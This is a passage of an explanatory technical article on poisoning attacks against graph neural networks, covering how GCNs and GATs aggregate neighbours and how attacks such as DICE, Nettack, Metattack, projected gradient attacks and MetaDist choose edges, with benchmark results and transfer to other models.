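# Poisoning attacks on graph neural networks and defences that learn from clean graphs to detect adversarial edges

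## How graph neural networks use edges, and what poisoning a graph means

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data points with links between them, such as papers linked by citations or accounts linked by friendships. It computes a representation of each point by combining the point's own features with those of its neighbours. A poisoning attack on a GNN changes the graph before training, usually by adding a few false links, so that a model trained on it makes wrong predictions. Some defences use other graphs that the defender believes are clean. The defender attacks those graphs, trains a model to recognise the added links, and then applies what the model has learned to a graph that may already contain false links. *Transferring Robustness for Graph Neural Network Against Poisoning Attacks* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents an early defence of this kind, called PA-GNN.

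### Graphs, features and labels

A graph consists of nodes and edges that each join two nodes. In a citation network, the nodes are documents, and an edge joins two documents when one cites the other. Tang and colleagues give a commercial example in which the nodes are restaurants, and an edge joins two restaurants when enough of the same people have reviewed both. Every node also has a list of numbers called its features. A document's features often record which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in it, with a 1 for each word present and a 0 for each one absent.

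Two matrices store a graph's node features and edges. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node. The adjacency matrix $A$ has one row and one column per node, and its entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. A node's degree is its number of edges. Inserting an edge changes a 0 in $A$ to a 1.

Node classification is the task of predicting labels, such as a paper's topic or a customer's type, for the unlabelled nodes in a partly labelled graph. Labels are usually scarce. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) gave their model the features of all documents but only 20 labels per class. On PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 documents in three classes, that makes 60 labels, or 0.3% of the nodes. The edges make up for much of this shortage. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised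 Learning* (2018), a two-layer network that used only the features reached an accuracy of 56%, while a two-layer GNN reached 80%.

Five datasets appear often in research on poisoning and its defences. The sizes below for the three citation networks come from Kipf and Welling, and those for Reddit and Yelp are averages over the graphs that Tang and colleagues built.

| Dataset | Nodes | An edge means | Classes | Size |
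|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | documents | a citation | 7 | 2,708 nodes, 5,429 edges |
| CiteSeer | documents | a citation | 6 | 3,327 nodes, 4,732 edges |
| PubMed | documents | a citation | 3 | 19,717 nodes, 44,338 edges |
| Reddit | discussion threads | the same user commented on both | 7 | 3,180 nodes, 14,950 edges |
| Yelp | places in one city | the same person reviewed both | 2 (restaurant or not) | 3,426 nodes, 90,431 edges (smaller cities); 15,757 nodes, 160,893 edges (larger cities) |

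Papers sometimes use different graphs under the same name, so their accuracies are only roughly comparable. Robustness experiments often use a reduced Cora of 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, and Tang and colleagues split PubMed into five pieces of about 1,061 nodes each. In the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, Bahi (2026) describes the citation networks as the long-standing default for this task, but now too small to tell good models apart.

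### One layer of a GNN

A GNN consists of layers, and nearly all designs share the same two steps. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the representation of node $i$ at layer $l$, starting from the node's features, and $N(i)$ for the set of its neighbours. Then

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \text{Update}\left(h_i^{(l)},\ \text{Aggregate}\left(\{h_j^{(l)} : j \in N(i)\}\right)\right).$$

The aggregation step condenses the neighbours' representations into one vector, and the update step combines that vector with the node's own representation. With two layers, a node's final representation depends on all nodes up to two edges away, so a false edge at one node also affects that node's neighbours. The last layer produces a probability for each class, and training adjusts the model's weights until these probabilities fit the labelled nodes.

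Designs differ mainly in how they aggregate. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling takes an average with fixed proportions:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}\ W^{(l)} h_j^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of trainable weights shared by all nodes, $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum includes the node itself. Training changes $W^{(l)}$, but the share each neighbour receives depends only on degrees. A new edge therefore gets a share automatically, and it shrinks the share of every genuine neighbour by raising $d_i$.

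The graph attention network (GAT), which Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Graph Attention Networks*, learns the shares instead. For each edge it computes a score from the features at both ends, and a softmax turns the scores around a node into positive weights that sum to one:

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\left(a^\top [W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\right), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(e_{ik})}.$$

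The vector $a$ is trainable, $\|$ denotes joining two vectors end to end, and LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The new representation is the sum of the neighbours' transformed features, each multiplied by its weight $\alpha_{ij}$. In practice, the neighbourhood also includes the node itself here. Since the weights sum to one, reducing one neighbour's weight increases the combined weight of the rest.

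### What a few false neighbours do to an average

Suppose each node has a single number, positive for one class and negative for the other, and a layer takes the average over a node's neighbours. A node has three genuine neighbours, each with the value +1, so the average is 1. An attacker inserts edges to two nodes with the value −1. The average falls to (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, which is still positive, but only slightly. With four such edges, the average is (3 − 4)/7, or about −0.14, and the prediction flips.

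If the average in the example also includes the node's own value of +1, as in a GCN, four insertions bring it exactly to zero and the attacker needs a fifth to make it negative. If the node has thirty genuine neighbours instead of three, four insertions only lower the average to 0.76. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, likewise observed in real attacks that nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack than nodes with few. If the model gives each inserted edge a quarter of the weight of a genuine one, four insertions leave the average in the original three-neighbour example at (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, which is still positive.

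A GAT could in principle learn such weights, but ordinary training does little to encourage this. The labels are its only supervision, and as Tang and colleagues point out, nothing in training marks which edges are genuine and which are adversarial. Experiments by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, show that the learned weights help little by themselves. Poisoning Cora with changes amounting to 20% of its edges reduced a GCN's accuracy from 83% to 32% and a GAT's from 84% to 42%.

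### Kinds of attack

A poisoning attack alters the graph before training and so corrupts the weights the model learns, whereas an evasion attack alters it after training, when the weights are fixed. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, argue that poisoning is the natural threat for node classification. Labelled and unlabelled nodes belong to the same graph, and the defender trains on all of it before making predictions, so changing the graph near an unlabelled node also changes the training data.

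Poisoning is also the harder problem for the attacker, who has to anticipate the training. If $G'$ is the altered graph, $f_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$, $L_{\text{train}}$ the loss that the defender minimises and $L_{\text{atk}}$ a measure of the damage, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{G'}\ L_{\text{atk}}\left(f_{\theta^*}(G')\right) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}\left(f_\theta(G')\right).$$

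The trained weights $\theta^*$ depend on the graph, so an exact search would require training a new model for every candidate graph. An evasion attack needs no retraining because $\theta^*$ comes from the clean graph and stays fixed.

Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack is meant to change the prediction for one chosen node, and the standard example is Nettack, by Zügner and colleagues. Researchers often measure a targeted attack's success by the classification margin, which is the probability the model gives to the true class minus the highest probability it gives to any other. The attack succeeds when the margin drops below zero. A global attack is meant to lower accuracy over the whole graph, and the standard example is Metattack, from *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019).

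The attacker does not need to control the target node. Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, which the attacker can manipulate, and require every changed edge to touch at least one attacker node. In their example, a fraudster hijacks a few accounts to change the prediction for an account the fraudster does not control.

A budget limits how much the attacker may change. For global attacks, researchers usually state it as a perturbation rate, the number of changed edges as a share of the edges in the clean graph. *Structack* (2021) uses a rate of 5%, which would allow 253 changed edges on the reduced Cora. Tang and colleagues test rates up to 30%. Budgets for targeted attacks are counts per node. Zhu and colleagues allowed as many changes as the target has edges. In the example above, that means three insertions, which bring the average to exactly zero. The budget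 is an imperfect proxy for the requirement that an attack escape notice. Because nobody can check a large graph by eye, Zügner and colleagues also require the altered graph to keep roughly the same distribution of degrees as the original.

Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker sees only its predictions. Much of the research on poisoning assumes a gray-box attacker, who knows the graph and the training labels but not the trained model. This attacker trains a surrogate model, chooses the edges that damage it most, and relies on those edges also damaging the victim's model. Most attackers in these experiments can connect any two nodes. Bahi cautions that real attackers may lack that freedom, in which case the measured damage overstates the practical danger. This caution applies less to social networks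 and review sites, where fake accounts are easy to create and adding an edge takes only one friend request or review.

### Homophily, and why attackers insert edges

Averaging over neighbours works because linked nodes tend to be alike, which is called homophily. The homophily ratio is the fraction of edges that join two nodes with the same label. Zhu and colleagues report ratios of 0.80 for Cora and PubMed and 0.74 for CiteSeer. Cora has seven classes, and if they were equal in size and its edges were placed at random, its ratio would be about 0.14. The tendency for linked nodes to differ is called heterophily.

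An attacker can mislead a GNN on a homophilous graph by lowering the graph's homophily, and Zhu and colleagues proved that no other method works in a simplified case. For a two-layer GNN without nonlinear functions, and with regular assumptions about features and degrees, a single change near a target node hurts the prediction only if it connects the target to a node of a different class or removes an edge between the target and a node of its own class. They then ran Nettack on Cora, PubMed and CiteSeer with one change per target. All 424 effective changes lowered homophily, and 423 of them added an edge.

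The rule has limits as a way to recognise adversarial edges. Many edges between different classes do no harm, and the rule weakens when homophily is low. On FB100, a graph with two classes and a homophily ratio of 0.53, only half of the effective changes raised heterophily as measured by the true labels. In every case, though, the new edge connected to a node that a GCN trained on the clean graph had assigned to a different class.

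Other attacks also favour inserting edges over deleting them, as Nettack does. Wu and colleagues found this in the several attacks they compared, and in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) the strongest attacks on every model, defended or not, mostly added edges. The averaging example shows one reason. Deleting one or even two of the three genuine neighbours leaves the average at 1 because those that remain still provide correct evidence, whereas an inserted neighbour adds misleading evidence. Insertion also offers far more choice, since the reduced Cora has 5,069 edges to delete but about 3.1 million unconnected pairs of nodes to join.

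Changing features is weaker still. In the attack budget used by Zügner and colleagues, one edge counts the same as one altered feature of one node. On Cora, the edge brings in a neighbour's entire vector of 1,433 features, while the altered feature changes a single entry, which averaging then dilutes. Wu and colleagues found that changing features alone generally failed to flip a prediction. In one attack they describe, on a node with three neighbours, Nettack could alter both features and edges. It left the features unchanged, removed the edge to one similar neighbour, and added edges to two nodes that shared no features with the target.

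Another result from Zhu and colleagues suggests that false neighbours are much worse than missing ones. Their comparison included a plain neural network that ignores edges, so an attack on edges cannot affect it. Under targeted attacks on CiteSeer, it classified the attacked nodes more accurately than any GNN in the comparison, including those with built-in defences. The defender would have done better to delete every edge than to use the poisoned graph. Tang and colleagues accordingly designed their defence against inserted edges.

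## How attackers choose which edges to insert

A poisoning attacker looks for the graph that does the most damage to a model trained on it. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because one optimisation (the training) sits inside another (the attack).

Attackers cannot in practice find the best set of edge changes exactly. An edge either exists or does not, so the attacker cannot improve the graph in small steps and has to search among whole graphs. On the reduced Cora, which has 3.1 million pairs of nodes, a budget of 253 changes allows more than $10^{1100}$ possible attacks. At one second per training run, trying every pair once would take 36 days and would determine only the first of the 253 changes. The attacker also cannot measure the damage directly, because it occurs on the unlabelled nodes, whose true labels the attacker does not know. Practical attacks therefore replace the problem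 with an easier one.

### DICE

The crudest replacement is a fixed rule with no optimisation. *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2016) proposed a rule called DICE, short for "disconnect internally, connect externally", to hide a group of people from algorithms that detect communities. These algorithms look for groups with many links inside and few to the outside, so the members cut some of the links among themselves and use the rest of their budget to add links to outsiders. On Facebook, that means unfriending some members and sending friend requests to non-members.

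Researchers who attack GNNs use a version of DICE based on classes instead of communities. Each change either joins two random nodes of different classes or removes an edge between two nodes of the same class. Every change lowers homophily, and the rule uses the true labels of all nodes, which a real attacker would not have. Even so, in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, DICE lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML, a version of Cora with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges, only from 83.4% to 82.0% at a perturbation rate of 5%, and to 80.5% at 10%. Evidently, joining different classes at random does little harm, and the attacker has to find the few pairs that matter.

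### Nettack

Nettack, the targeted attack by Zügner and colleagues, avoids the inner optimisation by training a surrogate once, on the clean graph, and then keeping its weights fixed. The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function between the layers. Let $\hat{A}$ be the matrix of the fixed shares that a GCN gives to each node's neighbours and to the node itself. Without the nonlinearity, the two weight matrices merge into one and the model becomes

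$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(\hat{A}^2 X W\right).$$

The softmax does not change which class scores highest, so Nettack drops it and measures the damage to a target $v$ of class $c_0$ by

$$L_s = \max_{c \ne c_0}\ [\hat{A}^2 X W]_{vc} - [\hat{A}^2 X W]_{vc_0}.$$

This is the classification margin with its sign reversed and scores in place of probabilities, so a positive value means the surrogate misclassifies the target.

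With $W$ fixed, the product $XW$ is a constant table of class scores, one row per node. Changing an edge affects the target's scores only through row $v$ of $\hat{A}^2$, which sets how much each node's scores contribute. Most entries in row $v$ are zero because a two-layer model only reaches nodes up to two edges away. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates an entry of $\hat{A}^2$ in constant time after an edge changes, so Nettack can compute the exact value of $L_s$ for every candidate. It applies the best change, then repeats the search on the updated graph until the budget runs out. The exact calculation is an advantage over attacks that estimate the effect of a change from the derivative of the loss, because Zügner and colleagues found that the derivative often disagreed with the actual effect, sometimes even in sign.

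Before scoring changes, Nettack discards those that would make the attack easy to notice. The degrees in many real networks roughly follow a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. Nettack fits one power law to the degrees of the clean and altered graphs together and a separate one to each graph. It compares the fits with a likelihood ratio test and accepts a change only if the test statistic stays below 0.004. This limit is much stricter than the 3.84 used in an ordinary test at the 5% level, and two samples from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time. A similar check on features allows a new word in a document only if it has occurred often enough alongside the words already there.

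Zügner and colleagues ran the attack on 40 correctly classified nodes in each of five random splits of the data, with a budget of the target's degree plus two, and trained a full GCN on each poisoned graph. The share of targets classified correctly fell from 90% to 1% on Cora-ML and from 88% to 2% on CiteSeer. When they instead joined the targets to random nodes of other classes, about 60% were still classified correctly on both datasets. High degree gave little protection under a budget that grows with degree: the GCN correctly classified 0.3% of targets with one to five neighbours and 5% of those with a hundred or more. The attack was less effective when it could manipulate only five of the target's neighbours and not the target itself, leaving 67% of the targets on Cora-ML correctly classified.

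Nettack is also fast. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 0.9 seconds per attack on Cora and 31 seconds on PubMed. Nettack is less suited to lowering accuracy over a whole graph. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, a version that applied Nettack to one random node after another did not finish within three days on Cora-ML.

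### Metattack

Metattack targets the whole graph and accounts for how changes to the graph affect training. It adapts a method for tuning hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training, such as the size of the training steps. The method differentiates the model's final loss with respect to a hyperparameter, through all the steps of training. Metattack treats every entry of the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and adjusts it to increase the final loss.

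Suppose training on the altered graph, with adjacency matrix $A'$, takes $T$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A').$$

The graph affects the final loss directly, through the neighbours that the trained model averages over, and indirectly, through the weights. The chain rule gives both parts:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{atk}}}{dA'} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A'} + \frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial \theta_T}\cdot\frac{d\theta_T}{dA'}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA'} = \frac{d\theta_t}{dA'} - \alpha\,\frac{d}{dA'}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t, A').$$

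The second equation carries the influence of the graph from one training step to the next. The whole derivative is called the meta-gradient. The attack then proceeds as follows, with the same linear surrogate as Nettack:

1. The attacker trains the surrogate on the clean graph and uses it to predict the labels of the unlabelled nodes. These predictions, called pseudo-labels, stand in for the true labels that the attacker lacks.
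2. Starting from new random weights, the attacker trains the surrogate for 100 steps on the current graph, using only the true labels of the labelled nodes.
3. The attacker computes the loss on the unlabelled nodes, with the pseudo-labels as the right answers, and its meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
4. Each pair receives the score $S(u,v) = (1 - 2A'_{uv})\, \frac{dL_{\text{atk}}}{dA'_{uv}}$. The factor in brackets is 1 for an unconnected pair and −1 for an existing edge, so a high score always means that changing the pair should raise the loss.
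5. The attacker changes the highest-scoring pair that passes Nettack's degree test and returns to the second step until the budget runs out.

The scores are estimates, because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change and the attacker changes an entry by a full 1. Retraining after every change limits how far the errors can build up.

At a rate of 5%, Metattack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 83.4% to 75.5% on Cora-ML and from 71.5% to 65.4% on CiteSeer. At 10%, accuracy fell to 65.5% and 61.4%, while a rate of 1% had hardly any effect. On CiteSeer, 5% was enough to make the GCN less accurate than a simple model that ignored the edges. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) reports results for rates up to 25%. On the reduced Cora, a GCN's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 76.7% at 5%, 65.6% at 10%, 48.7% at 20% and 38.4% at 25%.

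Two comparisons suggest that Metattack owes its strength to the indirect part of the derivative, which accounts for how the weights depend on the graph. At a 5% rate, a variant that kept only the direct part left the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML at 82.8%, which is less damage than DICE did. The other comparison exchanged graphs and weights after an attack at a 25% rate. Weights from the clean graph still reached 83% on the poisoned graph, while weights from the poisoned graph reached only about 50% on the clean one. Most of the harm was therefore in the weights, and repairing the graph after training would not have removed it. According to *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), Metattack also changes a much higher proportion of the edges next to labelled nodes than its nominal rate implies, which may be because only labelled nodes enter the training loss that determines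 the weights.

The pseudo-labels also helped when the rate of changes was 5%. A variant that instead raised the loss on the labelled nodes left accuracy on Cora-ML at 78.0%, 2.5 points higher than the full attack did, although at 10% this variant did more damage. The attack was also weaker when the attacker saw a subgraph with only 30% of the nodes. Changes at a rate of 10% then lowered accuracy on Cora-ML from 83.4% to 78.8% and barely affected the GCN on CiteSeer. Metattack's main practical limit is graph size, because it needs a derivative for every pair of nodes and has to keep the weights from every training step in memory. An ordinary graphics card can therefore handle about 20,000 nodes.

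### Projected gradient attacks

Attackers can also deal with discrete edges by allowing fractional changes during the search. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, gave each pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the attacker changes whether the two nodes are connected and 0 means no change. The loss varies smoothly with these numbers, so the attacker can adjust all pairs at once by gradient steps instead of committing to one change at a time.

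A gradient step can push numbers outside the range from 0 to 1 or push their sum above the budget. The attacker then projects the numbers onto the nearest permitted values by subtracting the same amount from each, setting any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The attacker chooses the amount so that the final sum equals the budget. Suppose the budget is one edge and three pairs have the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 after a step, which add up to 1.6. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 1. After 200 steps, Xu and colleagues used the numbers as probabilities to draw 20 random sets of whole changes and kept the most damaging set that respected the budget.

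The simpler version of this attack keeps the GCN's weights fixed. At a rate of 5%, it lowered a fixed GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.8% to 72.0%, compared with 77.3% for Metattack, and at 20% it lowered accuracy to 59.8%. This is an evasion setting, and the advantage disappears when the victim trains on the altered graph. In *Surrogate as Teacher*, Peng and Xu (2026) poisoned Cora this way at 5%, and a newly trained GCN reached 83.7%, slightly above the 82.8% it reached on the clean graph. The attack probably exploits the weights it was computed for, and training on the new graph produces different ones. Nettack also fixes the weights, but it makes all its changes around one node, where a few false neighbours can outweigh the genuine ones under almost any reasonable weights.

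Xu and colleagues also proposed a min-max version, which alternates between training the weights for several steps and adjusting the fractions. In their tests with retrained weights and 5% of edges changed, it was about as strong as Metattack. Accuracy on Cora was 69.2% under the min-max attack and 70.4% under Metattack, but they cautioned that the retrained weights might have been poor to begin with. A later attack, Meta-PGD, combines the projection with meta-gradients.

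### MetaDist and the current state

Later work kept Metattack's loop but changed the loss. Peng and Xu's attack, MetaDist, addresses two weaknesses of the pseudo-labels. Each pseudo-label assigns a node a single class even where the surrogate was unsure, and the pseudo-labels stay fixed while each inserted edge moves the graph further from the clean one.

MetaDist uses two surrogates, which Peng and Xu call the teacher and the student. The teacher begins with training on the clean graph, and the student trains on the current poisoned graph. Instead of a single label, the teacher supplies a probability $p_c$ for each class $c$ at each unlabelled node. If the student's probabilities are $q_c$, the attacker maximises the average over these nodes of

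$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \log\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

a measure of disagreement known as the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The reason for this choice is how strongly each node influences the search. Metattack's loss, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the pseudo-label. Its derivative is largest for nodes that the model already misclassifies with confidence, so the attacker wastes edges on them. GraD, proposed by Liu and colleagues in 2023, uses the probability itself instead of its logarithm, which shifts the emphasis to nodes whose classification is uncertain. The reverse divergence also emphasises these nodes, but more strongly. The table applies Peng and Xu's formulas to a simple two-class case in which the teacher gives the right class a probability of 0.99. Each entry is the total size of the derivatives of one node's loss with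 respect to its class scores.

| Student's probability for the right class | Cross-entropy (Metattack) | Probability (GraD) | Reverse divergence (MetaDist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (already misclassified) | 1.98 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 (undecided) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 (still correct) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

After inserting each edge, MetaDist updates the teacher's weights by one small step, using the gradient of the student's training loss. Fully retraining the teacher would make it identical to the student, leaving no disagreement between them to maximise.

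Peng and Xu compared eleven attacks at a rate of 5%, training a GCN from scratch on each poisoned graph. The table gives the GCN's accuracy in percent under eight of them. PolBlogs is a network of 1,222 political blogs in two classes, and AtkSE is a 2022 attack that makes Metattack's gradients more stable.

| Attack at 5% | Cora | CiteSeer | PolBlogs | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 72.1 | 95.2 | 85.6 |
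| Random changes | 81.8 | 71.7 | 91.7 | 84.9 |
| DICE | 82.4 | 71.6 | 89.0 | 84.5 |
| Projected gradient, cross-entropy | 83.7 | 72.4 | 93.2 | 85.7 |
| Projected gradient, margin | 80.5 | 70.0 | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| Metattack | 75.2 | 68.3 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| AtkSE | 77.2 | 65.2 | 76.0 | 75.4 |
| GraD | 69.5 | 60.5 | 74.4 | 79.9 |
| MetaDist | 67.2 | 57.6 | 68.1 | 73.8 |

With the same number of edges, MetaDist reduced the GCN's accuracy by about twice as much as Metattack on Cora and almost four times as much on CiteSeer. A defence that withstands Metattack at 5% has therefore been tested against a much weaker attack than MetaDist. MetaDist's lead over the next best attack is smaller, between 1.6 and 6 points. Most of its advantage comes from the loss function. When Peng and Xu replaced the reverse divergence with the ordinary one, $D(p \,\|\, q)$, the attack weakened and accuracy on Cora rose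 from 67.2% to 75.0%, whereas using a fixed teacher raised it only to 68.4%. The two strongest attacks, GraD and MetaDist, also differ in how confident the GCN is in its errors. After GraD, it typically gave its wrong answers a probability between 0.4 and 0.7, while after MetaDist many of these probabilities were close to 1, which makes the errors harder for a defence to reverse.

These accuracies depend on the features as well as on the attack. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, ran six attacks on edges against 24 models whose features came from language models. Accuracy fell less with these features than with simpler text features, especially at high rates. Other recent attacks apply to different settings. *Blackknife* (2026) shows how to rewire graphs with several types of nodes when the attacker sees only the target's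 surroundings. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, derived a formula for attacks on features.

### What the chosen edges have in common

Metattack, like Nettack, mostly inserts edges between nodes of different classes. On Cora-ML, 71.4% of its changes inserted an edge between classes and 9.4% inserted one within a class, so nearly nine in ten insertions joined different classes. The rest were deletions, 15.3% within a class and 3.9% between classes. The preference for insertion weakens as the budget grows. On the reduced Cora, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* lists 226 insertions and 27 deletions at a budget of 5%, but 981 insertions and 287 deletions at 25%.

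The inserted edges also join nodes with dissimilar features, which a defender can check without knowing any labels. In the same experiments, most of the edges Metattack added joined nodes with very few features in common, while most of the edges it deleted had joined similar nodes. *Sparse but Strong* (2023) measured the same tendency in a projected gradient attack on CiteSeer.

The insertions change the structure of the whole graph. Two papers that cite the same third paper often cite each other, and the clustering coefficient measures how often a node's neighbours are linked in this way. On the reduced Cora, it fell from 0.238 to 0.223 at 5% and to 0.194 at 25%, as expected when new edges join unrelated parts of the graph. The inserted edges also break patterns that genuine edges repeat, so the rank of the adjacency matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows, rose from 2,192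 to 2,263 at 5% and to 2,321 at 25%.

Attackers also have reason to prefer nodes of low degree. In a GCN, the weight given to a new neighbour $v$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{d_v+2}$, where $d_v$ is its degree before the insertion, so a neighbour that had one edge receives almost six times the weight of one that had 98. Fang and colleagues proved in a simplified model that, other things being equal, low-degree neighbours and dissimilar neighbours do the most harm. In their targeted attacks, the chosen nodes had average degrees of 1.7 to 1.9 on Cora, 1.6 to 1.8 on CiteSeer and about 1.2 on PubMed, compared with about 4, 2.8 and 4.5 over all nodes. The surrogate's confidence in these nodes' classes was also high, averaging above 99% on Cora and PubMed, so they carried unambiguous evidence for a wrong class.

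Those measurements partly reflect the design of the attacks, which rank candidates by a score that already favours low degrees. *GUARD* (2022) provides better evidence from several existing targeted attacks on Cora and PubMed. The attacks repeatedly chose the same small set of nodes, most of which had a degree of 2 or less. However, *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) found a correlation of only −0.15 between a node's degree and the effect of an edge to it.

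The preference for low-degree nodes is even weaker in global attacks. On Cora-ML, the degrees of the nodes that Metattack connected overlapped heavily with those of all nodes, and the attack only slightly favoured low-degree nodes and pairs that had been far apart. In *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), the edges changed by attacks scored higher than the original edges on most of ten structural measures, especially measures of node or edge centrality. Low degree is therefore a poor warning sign of an attack on the whole graph, though it is a plausible one for an attack on a single node.

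Dissimilarity is more dependable, although the weak results of DICE show that many edges with this trait are harmless. An attacker who knows the defence can also insert edges without it. The defence GNNGuard, for example, gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, and the strongest attacks on it in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* joined nodes with very similar features.

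## Why a poisoned graph harms models and tasks the attacker never saw

An attack transfers if the edges that damage the attacker's surrogate also harm the different model that the defender trains. It can also transfer between tasks that share a graph. Common tasks include node classification, link prediction (estimating which unconnected nodes should have an edge) and community detection (looking for densely connected groups). An evasion attack can also transfer to the poisoning setting, meaning its edges still do harm after the model is retrained.

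### From fixed weights to retrained ones

The simpler projected gradient attack fails to transfer to retrained models, but Nettack succeeds. Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on a GCN with fixed weights and on GCNs retrained on the altered graph. When the attack could change the target's own edges, the fixed and retrained GCNs both misclassified almost every target.

An attack is more likely to survive retraining if it makes the model more confident in the wrong class. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes MiBTack, an evasion attack that looks for the smallest set of edge changes that flips a prediction. A prediction that has only just flipped may flip back when the weights change, so the attacker can also require a minimum confidence in the wrong class. After retraining, accuracy on the attacked nodes was close to zero, and it fell further as the required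 confidence rose from 0 to 0.2.

### From one model to another

Zügner and colleagues also tested Nettack's edges on two models that differ more from the surrogate. The column network is a GNN that applies separate weights to a node's own representation and to its neighbours' average. DeepWalk, which is not a GNN, takes random walks along the edges and gives similar vectors, called embeddings, to nodes that often occur close together on the walks. It uses neither features nor labels, and a separate classifier then predicts labels from the embeddings.

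The table gives the percentage of targets that each model classified correctly after training on the poisoned graph. The random attack connects the target to nodes from other classes, and the indirect version of Nettack can manipulate only five of the target's neighbours.

| Graph | Model | Clean | Random | Nettack, direct | Nettack, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 90 | 61 | 1 | 67 |
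| Cora-ML | Column network | 84 | 52 | 17 | 68 |
| Cora-ML | DeepWalk | 82 | 46 | 2 | 59 |
| CiteSeer | GCN | 88 | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| CiteSeer | Column network | 76 | 52 | 20 | 54 |
| CiteSeer | DeepWalk | 71 | 38 | 1 | 48 |
| PolBlogs | GCN | 93 | 36 | 6 | 86 |
| PolBlogs | Column network | 92 | 56 | 47 | 62 |
| PolBlogs | DeepWalk | 63 | 30 | 6 | 91 |

The direct attack harmed DeepWalk as severely as it harmed the GCN, although the two models have little in common except the graph. The column network held up best, perhaps because it gives a node's own representation separate weights, so false neighbours cannot dilute it. The indirect attack transferred less reliably, and on PolBlogs DeepWalk classified more targets correctly after it than before. The direct attack still did considerable damage when Nettack had access to only the 10% of Cora-ML nearest the target, while the indirect attack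 needed about 75%.

Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, started from the other side and designed an attack on DeepWalk itself. Their attacker has no labels or features to work with, and cannot differentiate through DeepWalk's training because the random walks are sampled. They avoided the walks by using an earlier result that DeepWalk is equivalent to factorising a matrix computed from

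$$M = \frac{\text{vol}(A)}{T\,b}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{T} P^r\right) D^{-1}, \qquad P = D^{-1}A.$$

Here $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, and $P^r$ contains the probabilities of getting from one node to another in $r$ random steps. Two nodes count as occurring together if they are at most $T$ steps apart on a walk, $\text{vol}(A)$ is the sum of all entries of $A$, and $b$ is a training setting. DeepWalk raises entries of $M$ below 1 to 1, then factorises the logarithm of the result. The attack leaves out the logarithm to keep the calculation tractable.

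An embedding with $K$ numbers per node can preserve only the $K$ largest singular values of the matrix, which measure the strength of its independent patterns. The embedding's loss is what remains:

$$L = \left(\sum_{p > K} \sigma_p^2\right)^{1/2}.$$

The attacker looks for edge changes that increase $L$, so that even the best embedding describes the graph poorly. Recomputing the singular values for every candidate would take too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann instead bound them using the solutions of $Au = \lambda D u$, and estimate how each $\lambda_y$, with its vector $u_y$, shifts when the pair $(i,j)$ changes:

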